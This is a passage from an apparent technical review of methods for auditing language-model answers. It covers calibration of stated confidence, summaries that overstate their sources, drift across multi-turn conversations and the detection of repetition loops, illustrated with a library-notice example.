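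Training may explain why hedges carry so little information. In *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness*, Xia (2026) traced models' expressions of confidence to influential training texts and concluded that models may imitate generic phrases of certainty without learning when the evidence justifies them.

### Confidence as a percentage

Percentages stated by a model are easier to interpret than hedges, but they can be even less reliable. Terranova and colleagues compared four signals of confidence in 23 versions of open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions. The token probabilities of the answer letters were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten repeated answers, then hedges, and finally stated percentages. The models favoured percentages that were multiples of five. Some stated less than 25% confidence in an answer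 chosen from four options, although guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Token probabilities lost their advantage in a smaller test where the models wrote their answers freely. Their calibration error was 0.537, compared with 0.490 for hedges, and both are very poor. Terranova and colleagues explain that in free text the probabilities reflect fluency more than confidence in the answer. This makes saving them in the response record less useful than it seems.

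Even with fixed answer options, probabilities from a single wording can be too high. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) compared them with an average over five paraphrases of the same statement, counting a paraphrase as zero if it led to a different answer. Averaging cut the calibration error of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model from 0.193 to 0.053. The researchers also inserted "possibly" or "certainly" into the statements. The smaller models' probabilities did not follow the change in meaning, and the larger models' probabilities only began to.

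Agreement among repeated answers is a good measure of confidence when the model is usually right. *DirEAG* (Xu, Zhu and Gao, 2026) tested three older models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems. On GSM8K, which was fairly easy for Qwen2.5-7B, the model's stated percentages had a calibration error of 0.215, compared with 0.017 for agreement among five answers. On the harder GSM-Hard, the errors rose to 0.595 and 0.213. The model's single answers to these harder problems were right 35% of the time, so if its calibration errors were all towards overconfidence, its stated confidence averaged about 95%. Agreement was probably less reliable on GSM-Hard because the model often repeated the same mistake.

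The researchers' own method collects an answer and a confidence percentage from each of five prompts, ranging from cautious to confident. It uses problems with known answers to estimate how much each prompt distorts the percentage. It then adds up the adjusted support for each candidate answer and reserves some probability for the possibility that all of them are wrong. This reduced the error on the harder set to 0.056. However, the answers it selected were right 45% of the time, compared with 56% for the most frequent answer, so an auditor should check accuracy as well as calibration.

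### Training models to state confidence

Training can greatly improve the percentages that models state. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) have a model state the probability p that its answer is correct, then give it a reward of 2p − p² if the answer is correct and −p² if it is wrong. If the model's real chance of being right is q, its expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. The model therefore lowers its expected reward by overstating or understating its confidence.

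Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Stating 36% for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.23, so the model had also learned to give its correct answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones.

The choice of training examples can determine whether this works. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment on Gemma 3 4B, a small model that gave near-maximum confidence 98% of the time. Cacioli had the model answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, then trained it to state a percentage based on how many of the ten answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all. The preregistered plan excluded every question on which the model's most common answer was wrong.

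Cacioli measured the result by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell by almost eight points, so the preregistered rules required stopping. The plan had removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, and the model had learned to state 95% confidence in every answer as a result.

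Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the preregistered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 achieved by a measure based on token probabilities. A control model trained on shuffled percentages stayed at 0.501, so learning the format was not enough to produce the gain. But the model trained on unshuffled percentages rated almost every answer at either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers rated at 5% and 77% of those rated at 95%, which implies a calibration error of about 0.18. Its accuracy was also 7.5 percentage points lower than before training. On a different set of questions, its AUROC was only 0.616.

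Cacioli compares the AUROC of 0.774 with one of 0.999 for the ten repeated answers and estimates that training lost about 22.5% of the available signal. The comparison is misleading because the 0.999 comes from counting how many of the ten answers match the answer key. Without the key, an auditor can only count how often the answers agree with one another, so a model that made the same mistake ten times would look certain.

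### Correcting the wording afterwards

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the model alone and rewrite its answer so that the wording fits the chance of being right. Their method, RALC, has four steps:

1. **Estimate confidence.** In the version that worked best, the model answers the question 20 times, and a language model groups the answers by meaning. If 14 of the 20 agree that parking is free, the result is Beta(14, 6), with a mean of 0.70.
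2. **Correct the mean.** The formula is μ′ = σ(w × logit(μ) + b), where μ is the old mean, logit(μ) is the logarithm of μ/(1 − μ), and σ reverses that transformation. RALC learns w and b from questions with known answers. If w is 1 and b is −0.85, a mean of 0.70 becomes 0.50. The sum α + β stays at 20, so the new distribution is Beta(10, 10).
3. **Find suitable hedges.** A prepared list contains a distribution for each hedge. RALC selects the 30 hedges with the closest means, then keeps the five whose whole distributions are most similar to the target.
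4. **Rewrite.** A language model receives the answer and the five hedges, and might change "Parking is free" to "Parking may be free".

On three question sets, this version reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45 to 59%, averaged over five open-weight models. RALC as a whole also did better than simply telling the models to hedge. A correction learned on one question set and applied to another still reduced the error by at least 30%.

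They also measured faithfulness divergence, which is how much a reader's distribution would have to change once the reader learned whether the answer was right, multiplied by α + β. A wrong answer gets the heaviest penalty if it sounds confident and readers agree that it does. Faithfulness divergence fell by 22 to 66%.

Three small language models rated how confident the rewritten answers sounded. The same models had rated the hedges on the list, so if their ratings of a word like "may" differ from people's, the same error would affect both the method and its evaluation. Yeh and colleagues compared the models' ratings with human ratings from another study, which makes a large error less likely. Having people rate the rewritten answers would be more convincing.

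An auditor who has only the finished answer could use a version of RALC that starts from the answer's wording. That version reduced the calibration error by 38 to 43%. It can correct general overconfidence, but it cannot distinguish a true sentence from a false one worded with equal confidence. Neither version compares the answer with the supplied material, so "Parking may be free" could be well calibrated even if nothing in the library's notice supports it.

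### Weak, noisy and conflicting evidence

Researchers can test whether confidence follows the evidence by changing the evidence and keeping the question the same. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) pairs each question with different subsets of its evidence, without telling the model which subset it has. Some subsets contain the same amount of evidence but different pieces, so a model can't do well just by becoming more confident as the text gets longer. Confidence is still judged against how often the answers are right, but any difference in accuracy between subsets must come from the evidence.

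*NOVA* (2026) reports that models' average stated confidence rose when researchers added noise passages, some of them irrelevant, to the passage that contained the answer. Models also remained fairly confident when some of the passages were false. *NOVA* recommends that a model faced with conflicting passages rely on what it learned in training, because it can't reliably tell which passage is correct.

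This rule may be reasonable for general knowledge, but it would be a mistake at the library. If one notice allows four items and another allows six, the model's training can't show which is correct, and a confident answer would hide the conflict. The rule also looks risky in medicine, where *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) studies models that receive correct and misleading evidence together.

Models may also be bad at stating how strong the evidence for a claim is. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked open-weight models to grade the evidence behind medical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. Among the models that gave usable grades, median accuracy was 22%, and the grades had almost no correlation with the reference grades (−0.03). A simple classifier using the models' internal activations reached 47%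 accuracy and a correlation of 0.34. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry a signal about evidence strength that they do not express.

The difference in accuracy exaggerates that signal. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 were graded "low", so someone who always answered "low" would have been right 49% of the time, slightly more often than the classifier. The classifier was trained on more than 14,000 graded claims, so it could learn which grades were common, while the models saw at most eight examples. The correlations are better evidence of a signal, but Tayebi Arasteh found that the signal came largely from the words in the claims and did not carry over to other grading systems. The models also saw only the claims, not the studies behind them, so the results are a poor guide to how well a model can grade evidence it is given.

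### Summaries that overstate their sources

Summaries are a more direct test because the source is the only evidence a summary needs. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it applied a finding to a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), used the present tense, or recommended an action.

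Among 100 medical abstracts, 20% had a broad conclusion, compared with 31% of summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46% by DeepSeek, 65% by ChatGPT-4o and 89% by LLaMA 3.3 70B. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies often increased the share of broad conclusions. It rose to 87% for DeepSeek and 80% for ChatGPT-4o, but fell to 24% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

For 100 medical articles, the researchers also had expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*. The paper reports that the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than the expert ones to contain broad generalizations, but this figure is an odds ratio (4.85), which is larger than the ratio of the percentages. For LLaMA 3.3 70B, for example, the paper reports an odds ratio of 39 relative to the original abstracts, although the percentage rose from 20% to 89%, a ratio of about four and a half.

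Some of these changes are harmless, since a result reported in the past tense may well hold today. Peters and Chin-Yee used the scope of the source as their standard, which is also the right one for an audit against supplied material. They did not assess whether the broader conclusions were justified. They finished testing in March 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) studied hedges in medical records. From 1,200 documents, they extracted 9,184 medical findings, each paired with the phrase that expressed its certainty, such as "pneumonia" with "possible". GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then summarized the documents for clinicians and rewrote them for patients.

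When the models retained a finding, they kept its level of certainty only 34 to 46% of the time. They turned 38 to 45% of retained findings into definite statements and made only 1 to 2% less certain. Explicitly instructing the models to preserve uncertainty raised the share kept at the original level to between 43 and 63%, and helped more with the summaries than with the versions for patients.

More than a third of the pairs were denials such as "no evidence of pneumonia", so these rates do not describe hedged diagnoses alone. The rates also exclude findings the models dropped, which made up 45 to 67% of the total without the extra instruction. Two of the authors checked a sample of the extracted pairs and found that 82% were correct, so extraction errors probably account for some of the apparent changes.

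Models seem to recognize hedges better than they preserve them. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify phrases one at a time, it chose the correct level out of five 78% of the time. A separate check of the finished summary might therefore catch changes made during writing. But Gemini did worst on "possible" and "probable", so the check would be least reliable on subtle changes.

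A judge model may also accept broad claims too readily. *Generics in science communication* (2026), which compares how laypeople, scientists and models interpret unqualified generalizations, suggests that training models to trust scientific sources may lead them to overrate scientific claims. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings by citing established knowledge, which is sensible when judging whether a claim is true but a mistake when judging whether a particular source supports it.

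### "Visitors certainly want evening opening"

In the library's notice, a survey of 40 visitors "suggests evening opening might be popular". On Du and colleagues' scale, "suggests" marks a finding as probable and "might" marks it as possible, so two auditors could disagree about how certain the notice is. They should still agree that the answer is much more certain than the notice.

Even a unanimous survey would not have justified the word. If the 40 people had been a random sample and had all wanted evening opening, up to 7% of all visitors could still have been against it, at the usual 95% confidence level.

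The other two comparisons could easily miss this fault. An auditor can't learn from one sentence how often the model is right when it writes "certainly". Repeated runs might even make the sentence look better, because every run would start from the same notice. If none of 20 new answers contradicted the claim that visitors want evening opening, internal confidence would be 1. With a decisiveness of 0.98, F would also be 0.98, which is almost perfect even though the sentence overstates its evidence.

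When the record includes the notice, the auditor can mark the claim as lacking evidence and add that it is too certain and too broad. The auditor can also supply a sentence that the notice supports: "A survey of 40 visitors suggests that evening opening might be popular."

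## Experiments on drift from earlier context

An auditor needs the earlier turns as well as the library's notice to find every fault in the reading-room answer. In those turns, the user had asked for the 24-hour clock and at most five sentences, and "It closes at 5 pm" ignores the first request. Researchers use "drift" for several different faults, and a test that finds one can miss the others.

| Kind of drift | Earlier in the conversation | Later answer |
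|---|---|---|
| Broken instruction | The user asks for times on the 24-hour clock | "It closes at 5 pm" |
| Contradicted statement | The model writes that visitors may borrow four items | "You may borrow six items" |
| Dropped constraint | The user mentions being free only on Fridays | Recommends a visit on Tuesday |
| Wandering topic | The user asks about opening hours | Deals mostly with the library's history |

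An instruction tells the model how to answer, while a constraint limits which answers are useful. The boundary isn't sharp, but a dropped constraint is easier to overlook than a dropped instruction because the answer can seem complete without it. If an earlier statement was false, the model should contradict it and tell the user that it is doing so.

### Auditing against a list of commitments

An auditor can check for the first three kinds of drift with a list.

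1. Go through the earlier turns in order and write down every instruction, constraint and statement that could affect the answer, with the turn it came from.
2. Remove those that the user has withdrawn or replaced, and those that applied only to an earlier answer.
3. Check the answer against each remaining item.

For the reading-room answer, the list has two items from the user:

| Commitment | In force? | Result |
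|---|---|---|
| At most five sentences | Yes | Broken: the answer has six |
| Times on the 24-hour clock | Yes | Broken: "5 pm" appears twice |

"9:00" is acceptable on either clock. Deleting the repeated sentence would shorten the answer to five sentences, but the answer would still break the other instruction. If the user had written "am and pm are fine after all" before asking about visiting, the auditor would remove the second item, and "5 pm" would no longer be a fault.

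Users don't always withdraw an instruction that clearly. A user who asks the model to "explain everything about visiting" may or may not mean to lift the five-sentence limit. The auditor can put such items in a separate category, as with ambiguous claims in an audit of evidence support.

The result is only as good as the list, so if the auditor misses the remark about Fridays, a recommendation to visit on Tuesday will pass. The next section describes checks that a program can do, such as counting sentences or searching for "pm". A later section covers trials in which models audit their own answers against instructions and then revise them.

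### Why text similarity is a poor test

Comparing text embeddings takes less work than making a list. An embedding is a sequence of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An auditor could flag any answer whose embedding is far from those of the earlier turns.

Similarity to the earlier turns measures how much the subject has changed, but whether that change is a fault depends on what the user asked. If the user moves from opening hours to parking, a good answer will be unlike the earlier turns, and an answer that continues with opening hours will score better than it should. Similarity is even less useful for the other kinds of drift. For example, "Visitors may borrow six items" conflicts with "Visitors may borrow four items", but the two sentences are very similar in wording and subject.

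### Divergence from a reference model

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More*, compare probabilities instead of finished texts. At each turn, they give the same conversation to the tested model and to a reference model, and measure how much their predictions for the next token differ. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ q(y) × log(q(y) / p(y)),

where q(y) is the tested model's probability for token y, p(y) is the reference model's, and the sum covers all possible tokens. D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

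Suppose the text so far is "The reading room closes at", and treat each possible time as one token. The tested model gives "17:00" and "5 pm" a probability of 50% each, while the reference model gives them 90% and 10%. With natural logarithms, D is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Here the models differ in how likely they are to follow the instruction, but D would also be 0.51 if the same probabilities applied to "closes" and "shuts", where either word is fine. If both models gave "17:00" a probability of 10% and "5 pm" a probability of 90%, D would be zero and both would usually break the instruction. D alone therefore can't show whether the tested model has made an error. Dongre and colleagues themselves call it a proxy for drift and not a measure of correctness.

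The experiments used GPT-4.1 as the reference and tested Qwen2-7B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. One task was to rewrite a passage over eight turns as three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within a word limit, while new requests pushed for a more informal style. The other used τ-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations with shops and airlines, and the tested models played a customer with a fixed goal.

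Divergence did not keep growing in either task. In the rewriting task, it fluctuated around 15 for the larger Llama model and 17.5 for the smaller one. In τ-bench, the three models averaged between 5.8 and 6.9. Reminding them of the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced these averages by 6 to 12%. A judge model also rated how well the replies fitted the customer's profile and goal, and its ratings rose from between 2.7 and 2.9 to between 3.3 and 3.4 out of 5. The study's semantic similarity score fell slightly for two of the three models even though the judge rated their replies higher, which is another reason not to rely on similarity.

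The researchers conclude that drift settles at an equilibrium because something pulls the model back when it strays. To show this, they fit a line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next:

change in D = a + b × D.

A negative b means that high values of D tend to fall and low values tend to rise, which also happens when nothing pulls the model back. If D varied at random around a fixed average, a high value would usually be followed by one nearer the average, and b would be about −1. Without reminders, b was close to that value, at −0.96 for GPT-4.1 compared with itself and −1.05 for the larger Llama model.

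Other results from the fit are questionable. For the smaller Llama model with reminders, b was −2.44, which would mean that each departure from the equilibrium is followed by one 44% larger in the opposite direction. Reminders are supposed to lower the equilibrium, but the larger Llama model's estimated equilibrium rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with them. Eight turns give only seven changes to fit, so these results may be noise. The evidence suggests that divergence did not keep increasing over a short conversation, but it does little to explain why.

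The rewriting task also shows why an auditor should decide which commitments are in force before measuring drift. One later request was "Make it slightly more conversational." The system prompt, which sets the model's standing instructions, made the original constraints mandatory on every turn, so the study treats a formal rewrite as correct. In an ordinary conversation, most people would take that request to replace the formal tone, so a model could diverge from the reference by doing what the user wanted.

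The word limit is a clearer case, because nobody asked for longer text. In the paper's example, the smaller Llama model wrote 170 and then 160 words when the limit was 130, then went back under the limit after a reminder. Counting words would reveal this fault without a reference model.

### Tasks split across several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured whether models still solve a task when the user reveals it gradually. They took about 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, covering Python code, database queries, calls to software tools, school mathematics, table captions and summaries. They split each instruction into pieces with the help of a language model and checked the pieces by hand. In one mathematics problem, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. In later turns, the user adds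 that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and two melt every 15 minutes.

GPT-4o mini simulated the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. Fifteen models attempted each task ten times in each of three conditions: with the original instruction, with all the pieces as a bulleted list in one message, and with at most one piece per turn. The list controlled for any information lost in splitting and rewording. Scores with the list averaged 95.1% of those with the original instruction, so the rewording lowered scores only slightly.

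Spreading the pieces over several turns lowered scores by 39% on average, and every model did worse on every task. GPT-4.1 fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 96.6 to 72.6 on code. Scores dropped even though the scoring favoured the multi-turn format. Laban and colleagues explain in the version published in 2026 that a model could attempt an answer at every turn and got credit for its best one.

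In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting a task into just two pieces made results much less reliable, even though the conversation was short.

### Lower ability and lower reliability

Laban and colleagues describe the loss with two measures. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's scores over ten attempts at the same instruction, which represents a good run. Unreliability is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the task was split, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. They conclude that the loss is mostly in reliability, with only a small drop in ability.

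These figures are not two parts that add up to the 39%. Four of the six tasks have only two possible scores, 0 and 100. A model that solves such a task in eight of ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, and so does one that solves it in two of ten. A large fall in the success rate can therefore leave aptitude unchanged. The measures do show that many failures occurred in only some runs of a task, so one failed answer doesn't prove that the model can't do it.

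Reducing the randomness of the models' word choice helped much less when the task was split. Lowering the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 with the original instruction, but left it at around 30 with the split one. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

The researchers identify several likely causes. Models attempt full answers too early, filling in missing details with assumptions, and then rely too much on those attempts. They also give too much weight to the first and last turns and write long replies that may introduce further assumptions.

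One of their tests helps separate these causes from forgetting. After the split conversation, the user repeated every piece in a final message. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it got the same pieces in a single message with no earlier conversation. The last message contained all the pieces both times, so the remaining 14-point gap must come from the earlier conversation.

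The main limitation for an auditor is that the scores record only whether the final task succeeded. A wrong answer to the snowball problem might drop a constraint by omitting the melting, or it might contain an arithmetic mistake. The experiment shows that splitting a task causes more failures on average, but someone would have to check the failed answers against a list of commitments to learn how many failed because of drift.

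### Repeating the experiment on newer models

Newer models still perform worse when a task is split, though the drop appears smaller. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a new test by Laban's team, in which the loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Python improved most, with some models losing only 10 to 20%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the six kinds of task on five models:

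| Model | Loss when the task is split, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

These losses are in points, so they cannot be compared directly with the percentages from Laban's team. Laban and colleagues' published scores for GPT-4o imply a loss of about 28 points, compared with 19 in Li and colleagues' study. Li's team used a temperature of zero, scored only the last answer and took their code tasks from one benchmark instead of two, so a difference of several points between the studies may come entirely from the methods. Among the models Li's team tested, the two newest lost the least. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on unsplit tasks but not the smallest loss.

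Giving the model documents to work from doesn't remove the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) found that splitting a question across messages lowered average scores with every retrieval method it tested. Llama 3.3 70B led a Gemma model by 5.1 points when the question came in one message, but the two scored essentially the same when it came in pieces.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own replies cause the loss in score. They replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7, recovering a small part of the loss. The effect varied by task, with scores rising by 22 points for calls to software tools. Scores for code fell by 13 points, perhaps because the earlier drafts contained useful work. On tasks marked simply right or wrong, 303 of 595 failures became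 successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures.

Some of those changes would have happened in any rerun. To account for this, the researchers reran 40 selected Qwen3-14B conversations with and without the replacement. Scores improved by 36 points more with the replacement than without it, so the effect is real in those conversations, though they may not be typical.

In another test, the researchers replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting had lowered the score. About 58% of the replacements made no difference, and the effect of replacing a reply was almost unrelated to how recent it was. An auditor trying to find where a conversation went wrong therefore can't look only at the last few turns.

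Training can remove much of the loss. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to wait for missing information. They then trained each model, when the pieces of a problem were split across a conversation, to match the token probabilities it gave when it received them all at once. On mathematics problems, the models reached 92 to 100% of their original single-message scores. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) also reports improvement from rewarding models for declining to answer when it is too early, which supports the idea that premature answers are part of the cause.

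The method of Chen, Wu and Leskovec also suggests a better reference for measuring divergence, which is the same model given the same information in one message. Any divergence then comes from how the conversation presented that information, whereas GPT-4.1 and a small Llama model differ in training, knowledge and style even at the first turn. The divergence could still be a harmless difference in wording, and measuring it requires a new run.

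### Errors that follow earlier errors

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make more unsupported claims as a conversation continues. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims, and another language model writes two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far.

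For law, research and medicine, the researchers used 100 conversations per subject and sampled up to five claims from each answer. A judge model looked up each claim's cited source and counted the claim as hallucinated if the source didn't exist as cited or didn't fully support it. On a sample of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human annotators' consensus 97% of the time on whether the reference was correct and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim. For programming, the judge checked whole answers for non-existent packages and functions.

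Hallucination rates rose in later turns for the first three subjects and fell for programming. Fan and colleagues report that the same wrong references often reappear, and argue from this that models build on their own earlier mistakes. Their figures for research questions give this argument only limited support. Depending on the model, 3.7% to 20.5% of wrong first-turn references reappeared later. Across all seven models compared, 137 of 1,860 did, or about 7%.

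Even those 137 may not be copied from the first answer, because a model that misremembers a paper might cite it wrongly again without seeing that answer. An early mistake could also lead to different mistakes later, which this count would not include.

The follow-up questions may also have become harder. Fan and colleagues attribute the improvement in programming to conversations moving from broad requests to narrow ones, which gave the models less opportunity to make things up. The same narrowing could increase errors in the other subjects, because detailed questions about a research paper require rarer facts, which the study finds models struggle with. Asking the same follow-up question after a corrected first answer would help distinguish between the explanations.

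In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran that kind of test on a much simpler task. They gave models a table of common words, each with a number. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier errors were not counted again.

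Accuracy fell as the share of planted errors in the conversation history rose, even for larger models. With an error-free history, the largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100, so conversation length doesn't explain their decline. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

So errors can cause further errors, at least in this task. It is less clear whether this explains the rise in *HalluHard*, where reasoning did not consistently stop wrong references from reappearing. With reasoning on, the share fell from 20.5% to 12.5% for GPT-5.2 but rose from 5.4% to 9.4% for GPT-5.

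### Whether drift settles or grows

Fan and colleagues count claims that the cited sources don't support. Dongre and colleagues, who found that drift settles, measure how far a model's token probabilities are from GPT-4.1's. Both results could be true even though they seem to conflict. If the tested model and GPT-4.1 both started to make more mistakes of the same kind, the hallucination rate would rise while divergence stayed level.

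The conversations also differ in length. Those in *HalluHard* have only three turns, so the rise it found could level off in longer conversations.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) shows both patterns in a judge model's scores, out of 100, for answers to real patients' questions. Scores for GPT-4o and Gemini fell at the first follow-up question and then levelled off. GPT-5 scored higher but followed a similar pattern, falling from 75.2 to 59.0. Llama's score fell at every turn, reaching 38.8 by the fifth follow-up. Only 40 of the 238 conversations lasted that long, and follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, so lower scores don't necessarily mean that the models drifted from the earlier conversation.

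Some of the errors in *HalluHard* are not drift in any of the four senses. An answer that repeats a wrong citation from the first turn agrees with what the model wrote before, follows the user's instructions and stays on topic, so it would pass a check against a list of commitments. An auditor would find the error only by checking the citation again, even though it had already appeared in an earlier answer.

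## Measurements of repetition and broken format

The last two sentences of the library answer are identical, and a program can detect this without using the notice or analyzing what either sentence means. Programs can also detect a missing bracket or an answer that breaks off halfway. These checks take so little computation that an auditor can run them on every answer, but deciding which repetitions are faults is harder.

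### Counting repeated text

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. A common repetition score is

1 − (number of different n-grams / number of all n-grams),

often with n set to 4. Within its sentences, and ignoring punctuation, the library answer has 15 four-word sequences. Two of them repeat earlier ones ("It closes at 5" and "closes at 5 pm"), so 13 are different and the score is 1 − 13/15, or 0.13. If sequences may run from one sentence into the next, there are 30 of them with the same two repeats, and the score drops to 0.07. Two tools can therefore give quite different scores for the same text.

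*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), which studies models that listen and speak at the same time, sets its repetition threshold at 0.30 in windows of 32 words, because at that level a phrase occurs three times in the window. Two consecutive windows must reach the threshold, so a brief repeat does not count. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5 and never flags a text with fewer than eight four-grams. Some minimum is necessary because an answer that consisted only of "It closes at 5 pm. It closes at 5 pm." would score 0.5 after a single repeat if four-grams were counted within sentences.

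Another measure is the share of non-empty lines that repeat an earlier line. For the library answer, this share is 1/6 if each sentence is on its own line and zero if the answer is one paragraph.

Compression measures repetition across the whole text. A compression program can store the second copy of a passage as a short pointer to the first, so repetitive text shrinks more. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the compressed size by the original size, so a low ratio indicates repetition. Other researchers divide the original size by the compressed size, so a high ratio does. The ratio reflects both long repeated blocks and short repeated phrases, but it does not show where they are. It also means little for an answer of a few dozen words, which hardly compresses. *LoopGuard* reports a loop only if the compression ratio is low, few of the text's tokens are distinct, and the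 text has used at least 2,480 of its 2,500 permitted tokens.

Ordinary writing also contains repetition. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that as a text gets longer, its longest repeated passage grows faster in natural language than in random sequences. A repetition threshold that works for short answers may therefore wrongly flag too many long ones.

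### When repetition is correct

Suppose the library's visitor asks for each day's opening hours, and the model answers "The reading room is open on Monday from 9:00 to 17:00", followed by the same sentence for Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. The answer is correct and complete. Only 24 of the 40 four-word sequences within its sentences are different, so it scores 0.40, three times the faulty answer's score. The rule with 32-word windows would flag it too, since its two windows score 0.34 and 0.41. The share of repeated lines is zero because the day changes each time. A song with a chorus would fail both tests.

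De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, gave their judge model a good question for such cases: would deleting every occurrence but the first remove information that the task needs? The timetable would lose four days, while the library answer would lose nothing. Although the judge had this question in its prompt, reviewers overturned 17 of its 1,017 loop verdicts, mostly on lists or step-by-step searches that were still making progress.

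Computer code repeats a great deal, so penalizing repetition can break it. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied a strong penalty for reusing tokens to one of Google's Gemma 4 models. On one programming request, 22 of 30 answers ran to the output limit with increasingly broken syntax. In one of them, the model had already used the real command `writeln!` and began to write `writable!`, which does not exist. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), which tests a method for suppressing loops, includes prompts that require exact copying, structured formatting or necessary repetition. A test of a loop checker should include such prompts too.

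### Loops that the counts miss

Gemma 4 models often start repeating themselves in long factual lists. Asked for the 88 constellations, one model gave mostly correct names for the first 47 entries and then wrote "Volans" 41 times. A check for repeated four-word sequences would miss this run if it counted the item numbers as words, because the numbers keep changing. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore strip the numbering and flag four consecutive lines with the same content. Their checker also flags any text that ends in at least three exact copies of a passage of 5 to 40 tokens.

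People judged 81 outputs for repetition without seeing the checker's verdicts. The checker found 36 of the 44 repetitive outputs and raised five false alarms, for a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.82. Four of the false alarms came from lines that were empty after the checker stripped them. All eight misses contained long blocks that either exceeded 40 tokens or changed slightly between copies. The judges disagreed at first on 12 outputs, so some of these errors may be matters of opinion. The sample also had a fixed mix of flagged and unflagged outputs, so precision in ordinary use could be quite different.

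N-gram counts can miss loops that a reader would notice, because some loops have no fixed wording. With a higher output limit, the larger Gemma models sometimes wrote thousands of tokens about one episode title they could not recall, rephrasing remarks such as "Let me start over" until they reached the limit.

### From early models to reasoning models

Ari Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to repetitive machine text in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020). They found it most often with greedy decoding, in which a model takes the most probable next token at every step. De Negri and colleagues report that about 74% of the greedy continuations in that work ended in repetition. Researchers responded with new training methods such as unlikelihood training, which teaches a model to give repeated text a lower probability. Others linked the problem to repetition in the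 training data. Loops became less severe as models grew and the data improved, but returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models loop on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures, and counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times. At low temperature, 76% of responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped, compared with 37% from the 32-billion-parameter version. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, whose answers it was trained on, looped in 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B's rate was 51% on the hardest problems and 13% on the easiest.

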